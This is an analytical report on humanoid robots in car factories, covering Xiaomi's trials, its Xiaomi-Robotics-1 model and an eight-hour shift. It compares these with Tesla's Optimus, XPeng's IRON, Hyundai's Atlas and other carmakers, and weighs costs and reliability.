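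At the conference the robot worked as a florist. eWeek reports that it picked up bouquets, added scented sheets and handed them to visitors, and also shook hands, bumped fists and made heart gestures. Xiaomi said that a learned model controlled these movements, not a preset script. Picking up a wrapped bouquet without crushing it takes some care, but the robot could work at its own pace, and nobody measured how often it dropped one.

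eWeek also credits this robot with the factory record. The new CyberOne, or a prototype of it, very probably did the work that Xiaomi reported in July, though its part in the March trial is uncertain. For the November shift the evidence is better. 云飞 (2026), in *小米机器人进厂完成8小时长时作业*, writes that the "new-generation" Xiaomi robot worked it, and Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Discloses Dual-Line Robotics Progress* (2026) calls it the company's latest.

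In October Xiaomi presented another hand, with 21 degrees of freedom. A pair would have 42, compared with about 33 in the August robot's two hands, so this appears to be a new design. QbitAI reports that Xiaomi used the movements of assembly workers to work out how the hand's fingers should bend and how hard they should press. The 16 typical sections of the final assembly workshop that Xiaomi studied have 2,579 standard procedures, and the company recorded and analysed 1,827 of them, about 71%. None of the accounts of the November shift mentions the robots using this hand. QbitAI mentions a suction cup slipping, which suggests that at least one robot held the covers by suction rather than with its fingers.

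### Xiaomi-Robotics-1: learning from handheld grippers

In July Xiaomi also released a new VLA. Its predecessor, Xiaomi-Robotics-0, had learned largely from recordings of people operating robots remotely. Collecting these recordings is slow because every hour of data occupies both a robot and an operator. The recordings also tend to come from a few rooms and tasks.

For the new model, people did the tasks themselves with a gripper in each hand. The grippers, called UMI (Universal Manipulation Interface) devices, record how they move while cameras film the scene from the person's point of view. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes how Xiaomi collected more than 100,000 hours of these recordings in homes, shops, offices, industrial sites and outdoor spaces. That is about 135 times the 738 hours that Xiaomi's staff had recorded for the earlier model's Lego and towel tasks.

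Several reports misdescribe this collection. The 100,000 hours contain no robots, but Maxam (2026), in *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory*, calls them robot data. The recordings include industrial sites, but the paper does not identify the Beijing car factory as one of them. Christa nevertheless treats the model as evidence that Xiaomi feeds data from its own production back into its robots.

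#### Automatic labels

A VLA needs text alongside the movements to learn which movements belong to which instruction. Normally, people watch each recording, mark where one action ends and the next begins, and write a label. Watching 100,000 hours of recordings once would take one person about 50 working years.

Xiaomi instead used software to cut the recordings into clips of equal length. Another AI model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, then described where the grippers had moved in each clip and what had happened to the objects. The software labelled the whole collection in about two weeks. In training, the new model receives the start of a clip and the description, and learns to produce movements that would bring about the described change.

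The new model has the same two parts as Xiaomi-Robotics-0, a vision-language model and a diffusion transformer, but they learn together instead of in separate steps. Training minimises the sum of three errors:

L = L(flow) + L(regression) + 0.1 × L(text)

The first term is the diffusion transformer's flow-matching error, and the second is the error in the candidate movements that the vision-language model proposes. The third is the error in predicting text, which again guards against catastrophic forgetting. Xiaomi's researchers had to withhold the candidate movements from the diffusion transformer. Performance fell when it had access to them, probably because it copied them and attended less to the images.

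#### From grippers to robots

After the first stage, the model can steer a handheld gripper but not a robot, and it has learned from descriptions of change rather than the orders people give robots. A second stage, with about 10,000 hours of data, is meant to fix both problems. More than 7,200 of those hours come from Xiaomi's own robots, some with two fixed arms and some on wheels, working in homes. Another 1,000 or so are gripper recordings that people labelled with ordinary instructions, and the rest comes from public collections of robot data.

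To make the two kinds of data compatible, Xiaomi expresses each arm movement relative to the gripper's current position. A forward movement of 2 centimetres is then represented the same way whether a person or a robot makes it. This works well for grippers of a similar shape, but it is less clear how the skill would transfer to a five-fingered hand like the ones the factory robots use to handle nuts.

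#### More data or a larger model

Xiaomi tested how much the model gained from more data and from greater size. To limit computing costs, the researchers used only about 20,000 hours of gripper recordings, a fifth of the total. They trained a model with 5.1 billion parameters on about 2,500, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours, and measured how well it predicted movements in recordings it had not seen. With 5,000 hours or less, its errors fell and then rose again during training, a sign that it was memorising its examples. With 10,000 and 20,000 hours, they kept falling. Errors also fell as the model grew from 2.6 to 5.1 and then 10.5 billion parameters, but by less. The researchers conclude that the amount of data is now the main limit.

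They then put each version through the second stage and tested it on robots in rooms that weren't in its training data, using four household tasks: storing shoes, packing a bag, tidying a table and tidying a sofa. Without any gripper recordings, the 5.1-billion-parameter version succeeded 26% of the time. Training on an eighth of the 20,000 hours of recordings raised that to 53%, half raised it to 69%, and all of them raised it to 75%. The smallest model succeeded 61% of the time, the middle one 75% and the largest 79%.

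These robot results support the conclusion less clearly than the prediction errors do. Between 2,500 and 20,000 hours, the data doubled three times and success rose by 22 points, or about seven per doubling. The model's size doubled twice and added 18 points, or nine per doubling. Data had the larger effect only in the last step, where doubling it added six points and doubling the model's size added four. The first few thousand hours of gripper recordings clearly helped a great deal, but the scaling tests did not measure what the other 80,000 hours added.

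#### New tasks and simulated kitchens

Xiaomi also tested how quickly its model learns a new job, which is what a factory would care about most. It used four tasks that were absent from its own robot data: packing a phone, loading a washing machine, refilling a printer with paper and packing a box. The model was trained on an average of nine hours of recordings per task and then attempted each task ten times. It succeeded in 30 of the 40 attempts (75%), compared with 16 (40%) for π0.5, Physical Intelligence's model. The difference is too large to attribute to chance.

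The printer task is the most relevant to the side covers, because paper bends too. The new model refilled the printer in seven of ten attempts, while the better of its two rivals succeeded in two. With so little data, Xiaomi-Robotics-0 failed every attempt to load the washing machine, while the new model managed eight out of ten. If nine hours of recordings were enough to start a robot on a new station, Xiaomi could move its robots between jobs far more cheaply than before. But a 75% success rate is still lower than the nut station's in March.

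In simulation, the model set a record on RoboCasa365, a benchmark of kitchen tasks, succeeding in 57.4% of attempts against 46.6% for the previous best model. Almost all of the gain came from tasks with several steps. The model scored 57.1% on the ones it had seen in training, up from 48.3%, and 32.1% on new combinations, more than double the previous best of 14.9%. On simple actions, it scored 80.2% against 79.4%.

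Precision remained a weakness. The new model succeeded in 18.8% of attempts at the fine-control tasks in RoboDojo, another simulated benchmark, which was the highest rate of any model compared. That rate isn't comparable with results from a factory station that engineers have spent months refining, but it suggests that a general model still has to learn tasks such as fitting a nut over a pin.

#### Whether the factory robots run it

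No published source establishes that the factory robots use Xiaomi-Robotics-1, and the evidence suggests they did not use it for the results up to July. Xiaomi released the model in the same month as the 98% result, after the improvement had happened. The model's paper covers tests on household tasks and in simulation but none at a factory station, and the robots in it have wheels or fixed arms. In August, eWeek named Xiaomi-Robotics-0 as an example of the models behind the humanoid.

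The November announcement covered the factory and a second trial, in housing for Xiaomi's staff. IT Home's *小米机器人“双线突破”* (2026), which relays a post from Xiaomi's technology account, describes a system built on the new model, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, that worked in the apartments for over 30 minutes, across three rooms, on more than 50 tasks. The post names no model for the factory. Xiaomi would probably have mentioned its newest software if the factory robots had used it for an eight-hour shift, so they more likely still ran a descendant of the earlier model.

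QbitAI describes the apartment video as a single 32-minute shot, or about 38 seconds per task. The robot rolled on a wheeled base, swept crumbs off a table, straightened cushions and put cups and magazines away. Before leaving, it looked round the room for anything it had missed. To prepare the model, Xiaomi had recorded several hundred hours of data in the apartments, some from teleoperation and some from moments when a person pushed the robot or took over from it.

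### The eight-hour shift

Xiaomi reported the shift on 3 November, the opening day of the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, where it also received two awards. According to IT Home, Xiaomi said humanoids had attempted eight hours of work for the first time, at the side-cover station. It said the robots had met the station's production needs for the whole day, corrected anomalies on their own and coordinated with the line's systems. Lei Jun's post, reported in 中财网's *小米机器人首次挑战8小时稳定作业 机器人应用加速落地* (2026), adds the word "stable" but no figures.

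QbitAI's article is the fullest and most enthusiastic account. Two humanoids worked side by side, taking covers from boxes and slotting them into racks. Their software connected to the factory's manufacturing execution system, which tracks production and assigns work to stations, and to the network that directs the self-driving carts. When a rack was full, its cart left without anyone scanning a code or pressing a button, and an empty one took its place.

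Covers sometimes stuck in their slots or slipped, and the robots pulled them out and tried again. When a cover fell on the floor, a third robot, which Maxam describes as a humanoid upper body on a wheeled base, cleared it away. At least three robots therefore worked the shift, although most reports mention two.

A safety operator stood by throughout and, according to QbitAI, never had to step in. Maxam also reports Xiaomi's claim that the robots needed no human intervention all day. In July, Xiaomi had been less clear about interventions at the nut station.

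#### Batteries

When a robot's battery ran low, it walked to a charger and the other robot took over the station until it came back. The robots charged twice, 3 hours 2 minutes and 6 hours 3 minutes into the shift, according to a post on the Japanese blogging site note cited by Maxam. That suggests about three hours of work per charge, less than the four to five hours reported for Figure 03. The March trial also lasted three hours, perhaps because of battery life.

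The two accounts do not fully agree. QbitAI describes one robot standing in for the other, but if both had left at those times, the station would have been empty. The blog may have listed only the breaks that were easy to see in the video. Either way, one robot had to supply the line for a while, or the line had to use covers already in the racks.

#### Pace

Xiaomi did not publish the number of covers or the time each one took. According to Maxam, the electric-vehicle site Electrek pointed out that Xiaomi gave neither the total nor a success rate for the shift.

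The robots' pace can be estimated from the claim that they met the station's needs. At the fastest takt time, the line finishes about 379 cars in eight hours. If each car takes a left and a right side cover, the station had to supply about 758 covers. Each of the two robots would then have had to supply one every 76 seconds, or somewhat faster to make up for time spent charging.

That would be a slow pace. If a person needed 15 seconds to take a cover, turn and slot it in, one worker could do the whole shift's sorting in a little over three hours. The racks also hold a small stock of covers, so the timing is easier than at the nut station.

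"The whole day" probably means one shift. To sort the covers in eight hours for all of the 1,000 or so cars the factory makes a day, the two robots together would have needed to place one cover every 14 seconds, and no description suggests that they worked that fast. QbitAI also refers to a full shift's covers.

#### Errors

At July's 90% success rate, placing 758 covers would have produced about 76 failures, yet nobody stepped in during the shift. The 90% may have counted only first tries, with the robots then correcting most of their failures. The robots may instead have become much more reliable since July. Or some covers may have ended up on the floor or in the wrong slot without the safety operator intervening. Counts of self-corrections and dropped covers would show which explanation is right, but Xiaomi gave none.

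A whole shift without help would also give limited evidence of how often the robots need it. If they had needed a person at random, once every 2 hours 40 minutes on average, they would still have had about a 5% chance of getting through eight hours alone. The true interval is therefore probably longer, but it could be three hours or three hundred. The estimate also assumes that Xiaomi reported a typical attempt. "First attempted" suggests that there were few eight-hour runs to choose from, but it doesn't show how many shorter runs had ended early.

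### Doubts about the video

Qué!'s *Los robots humanoides de Xiaomi ya trabajan 8 horas seguidas* (2026) reported doubts on 18 November about how much real autonomy the video showed. Xiaomi's presentation gives reason for them, because the footage runs at between 10 and 100 times normal speed, according to QbitAI. At 100 times, a person who stepped in for ten seconds would appear for a tenth of a second, which a viewer could easily miss. Even at ten times, it is hard to judge how often a robot hesitated or how many tries a cover took.

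Slower footage would resolve only part of the question, because video cannot rule out teleoperation by someone in another room. A smooth recovery from a jam does not prove that software was in control either, since a skilled operator would recover in much the same way.

The robots seem to have worked on their own for most of the shift. Xiaomi had published the methods for this kind of control and had reported unflattering success rates for earlier work, including the 90% at this station. Steering two humanoids remotely for eight hours would also be tiring and expensive, and would bring little benefit to a company that wants to use the robots itself. Occasional remote help is harder to rule out, and in a factory its frequency would matter more than whether it happened at all.

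Xiaomi does not appear to have answered the doubts or released the missing counts by early December. ITBear called the company's approach "non-teleoperated" in an August headline, but that was three months before the shift, and the phrase may refer to how Xiaomi gathers training data. Xiaomi could answer most of the questions by publishing a log of the shift that lists every cover, every retry and every time a person took control. Much of that record probably exists already, because the robots report to the factory's production system.

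## Carmakers that build their own humanoids, compared with Xiaomi

Tesla, Hyundai and XPeng also develop humanoids and own car factories where they could use them. Tesla builds several hundred robots a week, Hyundai plans to put about 25,000 into its plants, and XPeng will send its first ones to showrooms. None of the three appears to have published a success rate or cycle time for a factory job, but the jobs they chose and the dates they had to change are better documented.

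### Tesla's Optimus

In May 2024 Tesla released a video of its Optimus humanoid picking up battery cells and placing them in a tray at one of its factories. The job resembles nut loading at Xiaomi because both involve putting small, identical metal parts in set places. But the cells are smooth cylinders, so unlike Xiaomi's ridged nuts, they fit their slots no matter how far they have turned in the robot's hand.

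Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, forecast "low production" of humanoid robots for Tesla's own factories by 2025 and hoped for "high production" in 2026, when other companies could have them too (Fortune, 2026). In a bolder forecast, he said several thousand robots would be doing "useful things" by the end of 2025 (Electrek, 2026).

On Tesla's earnings call in January 2026, an analyst asked how many robots were doing production work in its plants. Musk replied that Optimus had done "some basic tasks" but was "not in usage in our factories in a material way". The robots were there mainly to learn, and Tesla retired old versions as it developed new ones. About five weeks later, Xiaomi announced its three-hour run and gave a success rate, which was more than Tesla had disclosed after some 20 months of factory tests.

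#### Production without much work to do

Tesla has since made progress in manufacturing Optimus. It stopped building the Model S and Model X in early May 2026 and converted their line in Fremont, California, to build the robot. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) cites a report by the technology site The Information that output rose from a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter to several hundred in August. Managers wanted more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year.

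Even at 300 a week, Tesla would have built about 5,000 robots between the start of August and early December. That would roughly match the number Musk forecast for 2025, a year late, but the robots would still be less useful than he forecast. According to the same report, most of them are used for testing, training and data collection. Those in Tesla's factories work under supervision in tightly controlled areas, on specific tasks that Tesla has programmed.

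"Programmed" could mean a fixed routine or a model trained for a single job. If it means a trained model, these robots may be doing much the same kind of work as Xiaomi's, which also had one narrow task and, in November, a safety operator standing by. But Tesla has not identified the tasks or reported how often the robots succeed, so nobody outside the company can tell.

In its third-quarter report, Tesla described its Optimus line as being in an "Early Ramp" and announced its first humanoids of mass-production quality, according to 易 (2026) in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, an article for the Chinese business site Huxiu. Tesla left the entry for production capacity blank and gave no figures for output, orders or revenue.

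#### Hands, wear and data

On the 21 October earnings call, Musk named the AI, the electromechanical design and reliability as unsolved problems. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that reliability included making sure a robot did not wear out after a month of use.

The hand is the hardest part of the robot to engineer. Its fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects but tough enough to survive constant rubbing and pressure, and they can't heal like human skin. A Tesla engineer said the custom gears also raised concerns about reliability. These problems are consistent with Figure's experience at BMW, where the forearm failed more often than any other part. They also make the lack of a published mean time between failures more significant.

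Part of Tesla's problem with the AI is a shortage of data. Its cars record their surroundings as customers drive them, but no comparable fleet of robots exists. Tesla therefore plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots and have them practise tasks in an "Optimus Academy". At 300 robots a week, building them would take 33 to 67 weeks, so the Academy alone could absorb most of the output for months. At 1,000 a week, it would take 10 to 20 weeks.

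Xiaomi collected data much more cheaply for Xiaomi-Robotics-1, by having people record 100,000 hours of movement with handheld grippers and no robots. Tesla would produce as many hours in a day if 10,000 of its robots each practised for ten hours. But the two kinds of data are not equally useful. Xiaomi's recordings show people doing tasks competently, while a robot's practice contains many failures but comes from the hands and joints that the software has to control.

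Musk also argued on the call that many impressive humanoid demonstrations only follow a script and would not work in the real world. He promised that within a month or two there would be a video of Optimus doing tasks that Tesla had not programmed in advance. If The Information is right, the robots in Tesla's plants were still not doing such tasks by September.

Tesla now expects to deliver robots to other companies around the end of 2027. Owens (2026), in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, also reports that customer shipments could be ready in 2027, but 易 writes that Musk told investors not to expect large sales that year. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Tesla's Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* gave a similar date for large-scale production. Tesla is making 300 robots a week, which is 1.5% of the Fremont line's eventual target of a million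 a year, or about 20,000 a week.

### XPeng's IRON

XPeng, an electric carmaker in Guangzhou, began with factory work for its humanoid, IRON, and then largely moved away from it. In 2025 Newsgd's *XPeng's AI humanoid robot aiming for mass production in 2026* reported that IRON had entered factory training. XPeng emphasised the robot's hands, which had 22 degrees of freedom each and could do intricate tasks.

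By November 2025 XPeng's chief executive, He Xiaopeng, had lowered his expectations for humanoids in factory work. BGR's *Xpeng Debuts Humanoid Robot With Synthetic Skin* reports that XPeng had found robots not particularly effective in factories or at repetitive tasks. He Xiaopeng now expected IRON to succeed as a receptionist, tour guide or shopping assistant.

#### The problem of worn-out hands

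Some accounts of XPeng's change of plan say that driving screws wore out the robots' hands within weeks. XPeng does not appear to have published a test that supports a specific figure, so any such figure is best treated as anecdotal.

The underlying problem is believable. If a robot drove ten screws into each car on a line with a takt time of 76 seconds, it would drive almost 3,800 in an eight-hour shift. Each screw would load the same small joints and gears in much the same way. Musk's remark about robots that wear out after a month suggests that Tesla has seen something similar.

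At the stations Xiaomi chose, its robots avoid some of this strain because they do not tighten the nuts, and the side covers and empty boxes they handle are light. A success rate from these jobs therefore does not show that their hands could survive months of tightening nuts.

#### From the factory to the showroom

A showroom is an easier place for a humanoid robot to work than a factory. If a robot guide takes ten seconds too long to answer, no production line stops, and a wrong answer about a car's boot space is less serious than a damaged casting. The robot can also be useful without fine control of its fingers.

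Safety is harder in a showroom, however, because children and other untrained people can enter. IRON weighs 62 kilograms, so a fall could hurt someone. XPeng plans to let staff stop it through an app, physical buttons or a remote control with an emergency stop, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG IRON Production Set for January 2027, Official Debut Slated for Q2* (2026).

XPeng began trial production of its humanoid robots in July 2026 and opened a dedicated production line for them on 8 September. Xinhua's *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end* (2026) reports that machines carry out more than 80% of the line's core processes. The first robots are to work in XPeng's stores and industrial parks, where their jobs will include receiving customers, guiding visitors, making inspections and handling small items. A little of this work is industrial, but none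 of it is on a car production line.

In late November, He Xiaopeng moved mass production of XPeng's IRON robot to January 2027. IRON will start as an "intern" in the company's Chinese stores in the first quarter and officially launch in the second. He said the hands were still at an early stage and that the robot "certainly won't be a perfect employee".

He also said IRON was currently best at stable, repetitive tasks. Giving the same showroom tour 20 times a day is repetitive, but it doesn't require the millimetre precision of repetitive work on a production line, so his comment doesn't necessarily contradict what XPeng had concluded a year earlier.

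IRON's battery life also suits this work. Gasgoo reports that the robot runs for an hour and a half on a 20-minute charge. If it alternated between running and charging, it would be available about 82% of the time, which is acceptable for a tour guide but awkward at a station that must supply every car.

XPeng made this choice despite having ample money and staff. Its spending on robot development in 2026 is approaching 3 billion yuan, and nearly 10,000 people from its car business support the work. It also had a factory to experiment in and good reason to want the experiment to succeed. Its retreat is therefore one of the better arguments against expecting humanoids on car lines soon, though the argument would be stronger if XPeng had published what the robots tried and how often they failed.

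### Hyundai and Boston Dynamics

Hyundai owns 88% of Boston Dynamics, the American company that developed the humanoid Atlas. For years Atlas was a research robot known mainly for acrobatics. In October 2025, according to The Decoder, it sorted roof racks for the assembly line in a test at Hyundai's car plant in Georgia. The Robot Report says this was the first time Atlas had done real work outside the laboratory, and that it had no human help. Workers watched the robot practise.

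The roof racks were practice for part sequencing, which is also Figure 03's job at BMW and close to what Xiaomi's robots do with side covers. Boston Dynamics explains that a car plant builds many models and trim levels on the same line, so the installers need the right parts for each car. This variety makes the job hard to automate with fixed equipment. Three companies with different robots have chosen nearly the same work, which suggests it is one of the more promising uses for a humanoid.

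#### The production robot

Boston Dynamics presented a production version of Atlas in January 2026. It is 1.9 metres tall, 15 centimetres taller than the research model, and has 56 degrees of freedom. It can lift 30 kilograms repeatedly and 50 at most, far more than handling nuts or plastic covers requires.

Atlas's battery lasts about four hours, and the robot can replace it without help in less than three minutes, so it would be available almost 99% of the time. In Xiaomi's November shift, a second robot had to take over while the first recharged. Boston Dynamics also designed Atlas's limbs so that a technician can swap one in under five minutes. That would shorten stoppages caused by failures like the ones in Figure's forearm, though it wouldn't prevent the failures.

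Boston Dynamics (2026) announced that it had already committed all its Atlas deployments for that year to Google DeepMind and Hyundai's training centre in Georgia, so no robots were left for regular production work.

#### Training in Georgia

Hyundai's training centre, the Robotics Metaplant Application Center, imitates a car plant, with car bodies, shelves of parts and workbenches. Lee's *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US* (2026) reports that it began pilot operation in June and full operation on 22 September. The robots learn to prepare materials and sort parts into assembly order. IT之家's *现代汽车计划部署2.5万台波士顿动力Atlas机器人，并建设年产能3万台的美国工厂* (2026) adds that trainers steer them by teleoperation.

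A documentary released on 30 September shows Atlas bending down in front of a car, gripping a wheel and tyre with both arms and lifting them. In another scene, two of the robots work around the same vehicle while researchers stand beside them and watch monitors, according to The Korea Daily's *Atlas Humanoid Robot* (2026). Boston Dynamics made the film with Hyundai and Bloomberg Media Studio, so it is promotional. It shows that Atlas can handle heavy parts, but not how often it drops them.

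Hyundai Motor Group (2026) also stated that Atlas could learn most tasks in under a day. BGR's *Robots Are Taking Over The Human Labor Industry*, however, predicts that the robots will need at least several years of practice in a separate part of the plant before they do these jobs on the production line.

The two statements differ less than they seem to, because teaching a robot to do a task at all is much quicker than making it reliable in changing conditions and safe around people. In Xiaomi's experiment with bolts, for example, an arm learned in 101 minutes to succeed in every test, but the same software failed completely on a second arm.

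#### The timetable

Hyundai's schedule has stayed the same since January, and 권 (2026), in *공급망 구축부터 고난도 작업까지···2030 아틀라스 청사진 나왔다*, confirms its main dates as of 30 October:

- **2027:** The training centre moves to a building about ten times as large.
- **2028:** Atlas starts sequencing parts at the Georgia plant, and Hyundai aims to have the capacity to make 30,000 robots a year.
- **2030:** Atlas begins assembling components.

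Hyundai intends to put about 25,000 robots in its own and Kia's plants over the next few years. The planned robot factory could make that many in ten months at full capacity, so the pace of deployment will probably depend on how quickly Hyundai can find and approve suitable jobs. The company says it will validate the robots process by process.

In November, Boston Dynamics agreed to test Atlas at the chipmaker GlobalFoundries from early 2027, its first trial outside the car industry. The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026) also gives results for Spot, the company's four-legged inspection robot. Two Spots at GlobalFoundries' Singapore plant had covered about 900 kilometres since April and made more than 90,000 inspections, and 99% of their missions had succeeded.

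Those results don't apply to Atlas, because an inspection robot mostly walks and records and does not handle parts. But Boston Dynamics was willing to publish distances, counts and success rates for a robot in regular use, so the absence of such figures for Atlas probably reflects how early its training is.

### GAC, FAW and other Chinese carmakers

In December 2024, GAC, a state-owned carmaker in Guangzhou, presented GoMate, a robot with a humanoid upper body that moves on wheels. GAC has reported nearly 50 wheeled robots, whose jobs include patrols. Patrols test navigation and battery life, so even a long record of successful ones would be little evidence that a robot could place a nut on a pin.

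FAW, another state-owned company, has chosen bolt tightening and parts loading, factory jobs closer to Xiaomi's. Tightening demands more of the robot physically than anything in Xiaomi's trial, where the station's equipment did the tightening.

Chery has concentrated on dealership showrooms, where its humanoid, Mornine, introduces cars to customers. Mornine therefore competes with XPeng's IRON rather than with Xiaomi's factory robots.

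The best-documented robotics work at BYD, Dongfeng and Seres involves partners. BYD began recruiting engineers for its own robotics team in late 2024, but the humanoids that trained in its factory came from UBTech. In 2025 a Dongfeng subsidiary planned to use 20 UBTech robots for inspection and other jobs on its line. In October 2025 a Seres subsidiary agreed to develop robot software with Volcano Engine, the cloud business of ByteDance. None of this is evidence that a robot designed by one of these carmakers can do a production job.

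### Which comparisons are fair

The table compares Xiaomi's results with those of the three best-known in-house programmes and with the strongest evidence from robots bought from outside suppliers. A blank cell means no figure appears to have been published.

| Company and robot | Task | Robots | Hours | Pace | Success rate | Interventions | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi, March 2026 | Loading nuts | 2 | 3 | Within 76 s | 90.2%, both sides | Accounts conflict | Xiaomi |
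| Xiaomi, July 2026 | Loading nuts | | | | 98%, both sides | | Xiaomi |
| Xiaomi, July 2026 | Sorting side covers | | 0.25 (video) | | 90% | | Xiaomi |
| Xiaomi, November 2026 | Sorting side covers | 2, plus 1 to clear up | 8 | Met the station's needs | | None | Xiaomi |
| Tesla, Optimus | Unnamed tasks in supervised areas | | | | | | Lambert, citing The Information |
| XPeng, IRON | Factory training | | | | | | Newsgd |
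| Hyundai, Atlas | Sorting roof racks and other parts, in training | | | | | | The Robot Report, Lee |
| BMW, Figure 02 | Placing sheet metal | 1 or 2 | Over 1,250 | 84 s target, about 150 s average | Target above 99% | Target of none | Figure; BMW confirmed the hours |
| Fulin, AgiBot A2-W | Carrying boxes | | 3 (livestream) | Over 800 boxes per shift | | | AgiBot |
| Various plants, UBTech Walker S2 | Stacking boxes, checking quality | | | 30–50% of human productivity | | | UBTech |

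The jobs differ most in tolerance, which is how far a part can be from its ideal position before the next step fails. A box can usually sit a centimetre or two out of place on a shelf. At BMW, the limit for sheet metal was 5 millimetres. Xiaomi has not published a limit for its nuts, but they fit closely over the pin, so the limit is probably a millimetre or less. A 98% success rate is therefore a better result with nuts than with boxes.

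However, ranking the robots by placement tolerance alone would be wrong, because their tasks are also difficult in other ways. Figure 02 had to carry large panels, while Xiaomi's robots stood still to load nuts. Atlas practises with wheels that are too heavy for many smaller humanoids.

The number of parts in a cycle also affects the success rate. Xiaomi's robots fit one nut on each side, so their 98% success rate means about ten failures per 1,000 nuts if the two sides fail independently. Figure's 99% target for three panels allows just over three failures per 1,000 panels. Because Xiaomi's rate is a result and Figure's is a target, the comparison shows only that Xiaomi's robots had not yet reached the standard Figure set for an easier placement.

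Running time is easier to compare across different jobs, because motors, batteries and software can fail in any of them. Xiaomi has described two long runs, of three and eight hours. Figure 02 ran for more than 100 times as long in the BMW pilot. Xiaomi's robots have probably worked many more hours than the company has reported, but two runs are too few for outsiders to judge their endurance.

BMW's hours are also more trustworthy because BMW, the customer, confirmed its supplier's total. In every other row of the table, the figures come from a company that made or sells the robot, or from reports with few details. Hyundai both owns Boston Dynamics and is its customer, so its future results will need the same caution as Xiaomi's.

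Box counts are hard to interpret. *Shanghai-made robots become full-time factory workers* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2025) reports that a team of A2-W robots completed two full shifts during a three-hour livestream and moved over 800 boxes in each. If both shifts fitted into the three hours, the team moved a box about every seven seconds, but if each shift lasted eight hours, it moved one about every 36 seconds. Neither figure gives the pace of a single robot without the number of robots in the team.

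Part sequencing is the fairest comparison for Xiaomi's latest work, since Figure 03, Atlas and Xiaomi's robots all pick varied parts and put them where they are needed on the line. Xiaomi has published the most about this job, and Hyundai does not plan to start it until 2028, which might suggest that Xiaomi is more than a year ahead.

That conclusion would overstate Xiaomi's progress. Its eight-hour shift was a first attempt with a safety operator present, whereas Hyundai's date is for introducing Atlas to regular production after validation. Atlas sorted roof racks without help in October 2025, a year before Xiaomi's shift. A proper comparison would need Xiaomi's date for leaving a sequencing station to its robots every day, which the company has not given.

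## The five-year plan: why a humanoid, at what cost, and whose work

Lei Jun forecast on 2 March 2026 that Xiaomi would use large numbers of humanoids within five years, but he gave no figure or interim targets. TechNode reports that the plan covers Xiaomi's production facilities in general, so it may extend beyond the car plant to the appliance factory. The Beijing plant alone, which runs two shifts of about 1,000 people, could use a few hundred robots. If humanoids took over a tenth of the positions and worked at half a person's pace, Xiaomi would need about 200, plus spares, compared with at least three in the November shift.

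### Xiaomi's plans and budget

Xiaomi does not yet sell humanoids. In August, eWeek reported, citing the Chinese business site 36Kr, that the robotics business had no revenue from outside the company and was still working on prototypes and internal tests. Lu Weibing had said that humanoids were some distance from mass commercialisation.

Lu was more ambitious on the earnings call of 24 November. 杨 (2026) reports in *1072亿元，小米集团最新“成绩单”出炉！卢伟冰谈内存涨价，透露具身机器人聚焦三大方向* that he called factory lines the most practical place to start and thought the robot industry might outgrow the car industry. The two positions are compatible, because Xiaomi can use robots in its own factories long before they are good enough to sell.

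According to Gasgoo, Xiaomi spent 105.5 billion yuan on research and development from 2021 to 2025, including 33.1 billion in 2025. It plans to spend more than 200 billion over the next five years, and has set aside more than 60 billion for AI over the next three. The AI money also covers language models and other work, and Xiaomi does not appear to have published a budget for robots alone.

The overall target averages 40 billion yuan a year, slightly above the current rate. 杨 (2026) reports in *小米Q3财报出炉*, an article for the technology site Zhidongxi, that Xiaomi spent 27.4 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than 30% of it on AI. AI spending was therefore at least 8.2 billion, or about 11 billion over a full year at that rate. Xiaomi would have to nearly double its AI spending to reach 20 billion a year, unless the true share is well above 30%.

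Xiaomi's adjusted profit fell by 56.8% in the third quarter, to 4.9 billion yuan, partly because memory chips had become more expensive. The company spent almost twice that amount on research in the same three months. Lu said the pressure on profits had not changed its plans to invest in AI, chips and robots.

### The case for a humanoid

People still do many jobs in car plants, and the shelves, boxes and walkways suit a person's height and reach. A robot of similar size can take over a worker's station without much rebuilding, and if it breaks down, a worker can replace it the same day. Kelvin Lau, an analyst at Daiwa Capital Markets, said in The Irish Times that humanoids could be useful in factories not originally designed for automation.

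Supporters also argue that a humanoid can move between production lines. If Xiaomi redesigned the cast floor of its cars, a purpose-built nut loader might need new tooling, whereas a humanoid would need new training. Xiaomi's robots have loaded nuts, sorted covers and folded boxes, which partly supports the argument, but Xiaomi has not reported one robot switching between these jobs during a shift. Michael Tam of UBTech conceded in January that a person still had to change the robot's hand for different tasks.

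Tam also argued that the more robots a company has working in real factories, the more recordings it has for training the next generation. This matters less for Xiaomi than for UBTech, because Xiaomi can also train on its handheld-gripper recordings. But those recordings don't show how a robot's own fingers slip on a nut, and Xiaomi needs that kind of data to fix the failures at its stations.

### The case for a simpler machine

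A fixed arm would probably load nuts faster and more reliably than a humanoid. The feeder could turn each nut to a known angle, and a gripper shaped to fit the nut could hold it at that angle until the arm pushed it onto the pin. The movement might take only a few seconds.

Xiaomi's station already has most of the equipment an ordinary robot arm would need. In *China builds 85% of the world’s humanoids robots for cheap at scale* (Chan, 2026), Samm Sacks of the think tank New America makes the related criticism that humanoids are expensive to produce, fragile and "dependent on highly structured environments". Preparing such a carefully structured station for a humanoid involves much of the work of installing an ordinary arm.

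The nut station is therefore a better test of dexterity than of the business case. Side covers are a stronger candidate for testing the business case because they bend and come in several types.

Analysts quoted in The Irish Times add that humanoids need their own power supply and have many more moving joints than a fixed arm. The extra joints can make a robot much less reliable. Suppose each joint fails on average once every 20,000 hours, and any failure stops the machine. An arm with six joints would then stop about once every 3,300 hours. Xiaomi's August robot, with 66 degrees of freedom, would stop about once every 300 hours, or every 19 days if it worked two eight-hour shifts a day.

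Removing the legs would eliminate about 12 degrees of freedom but raise the interval only to about 370 hours, because the hands have many more. A legged robot that loses power while standing can also fall on someone.

### Wheels as a compromise

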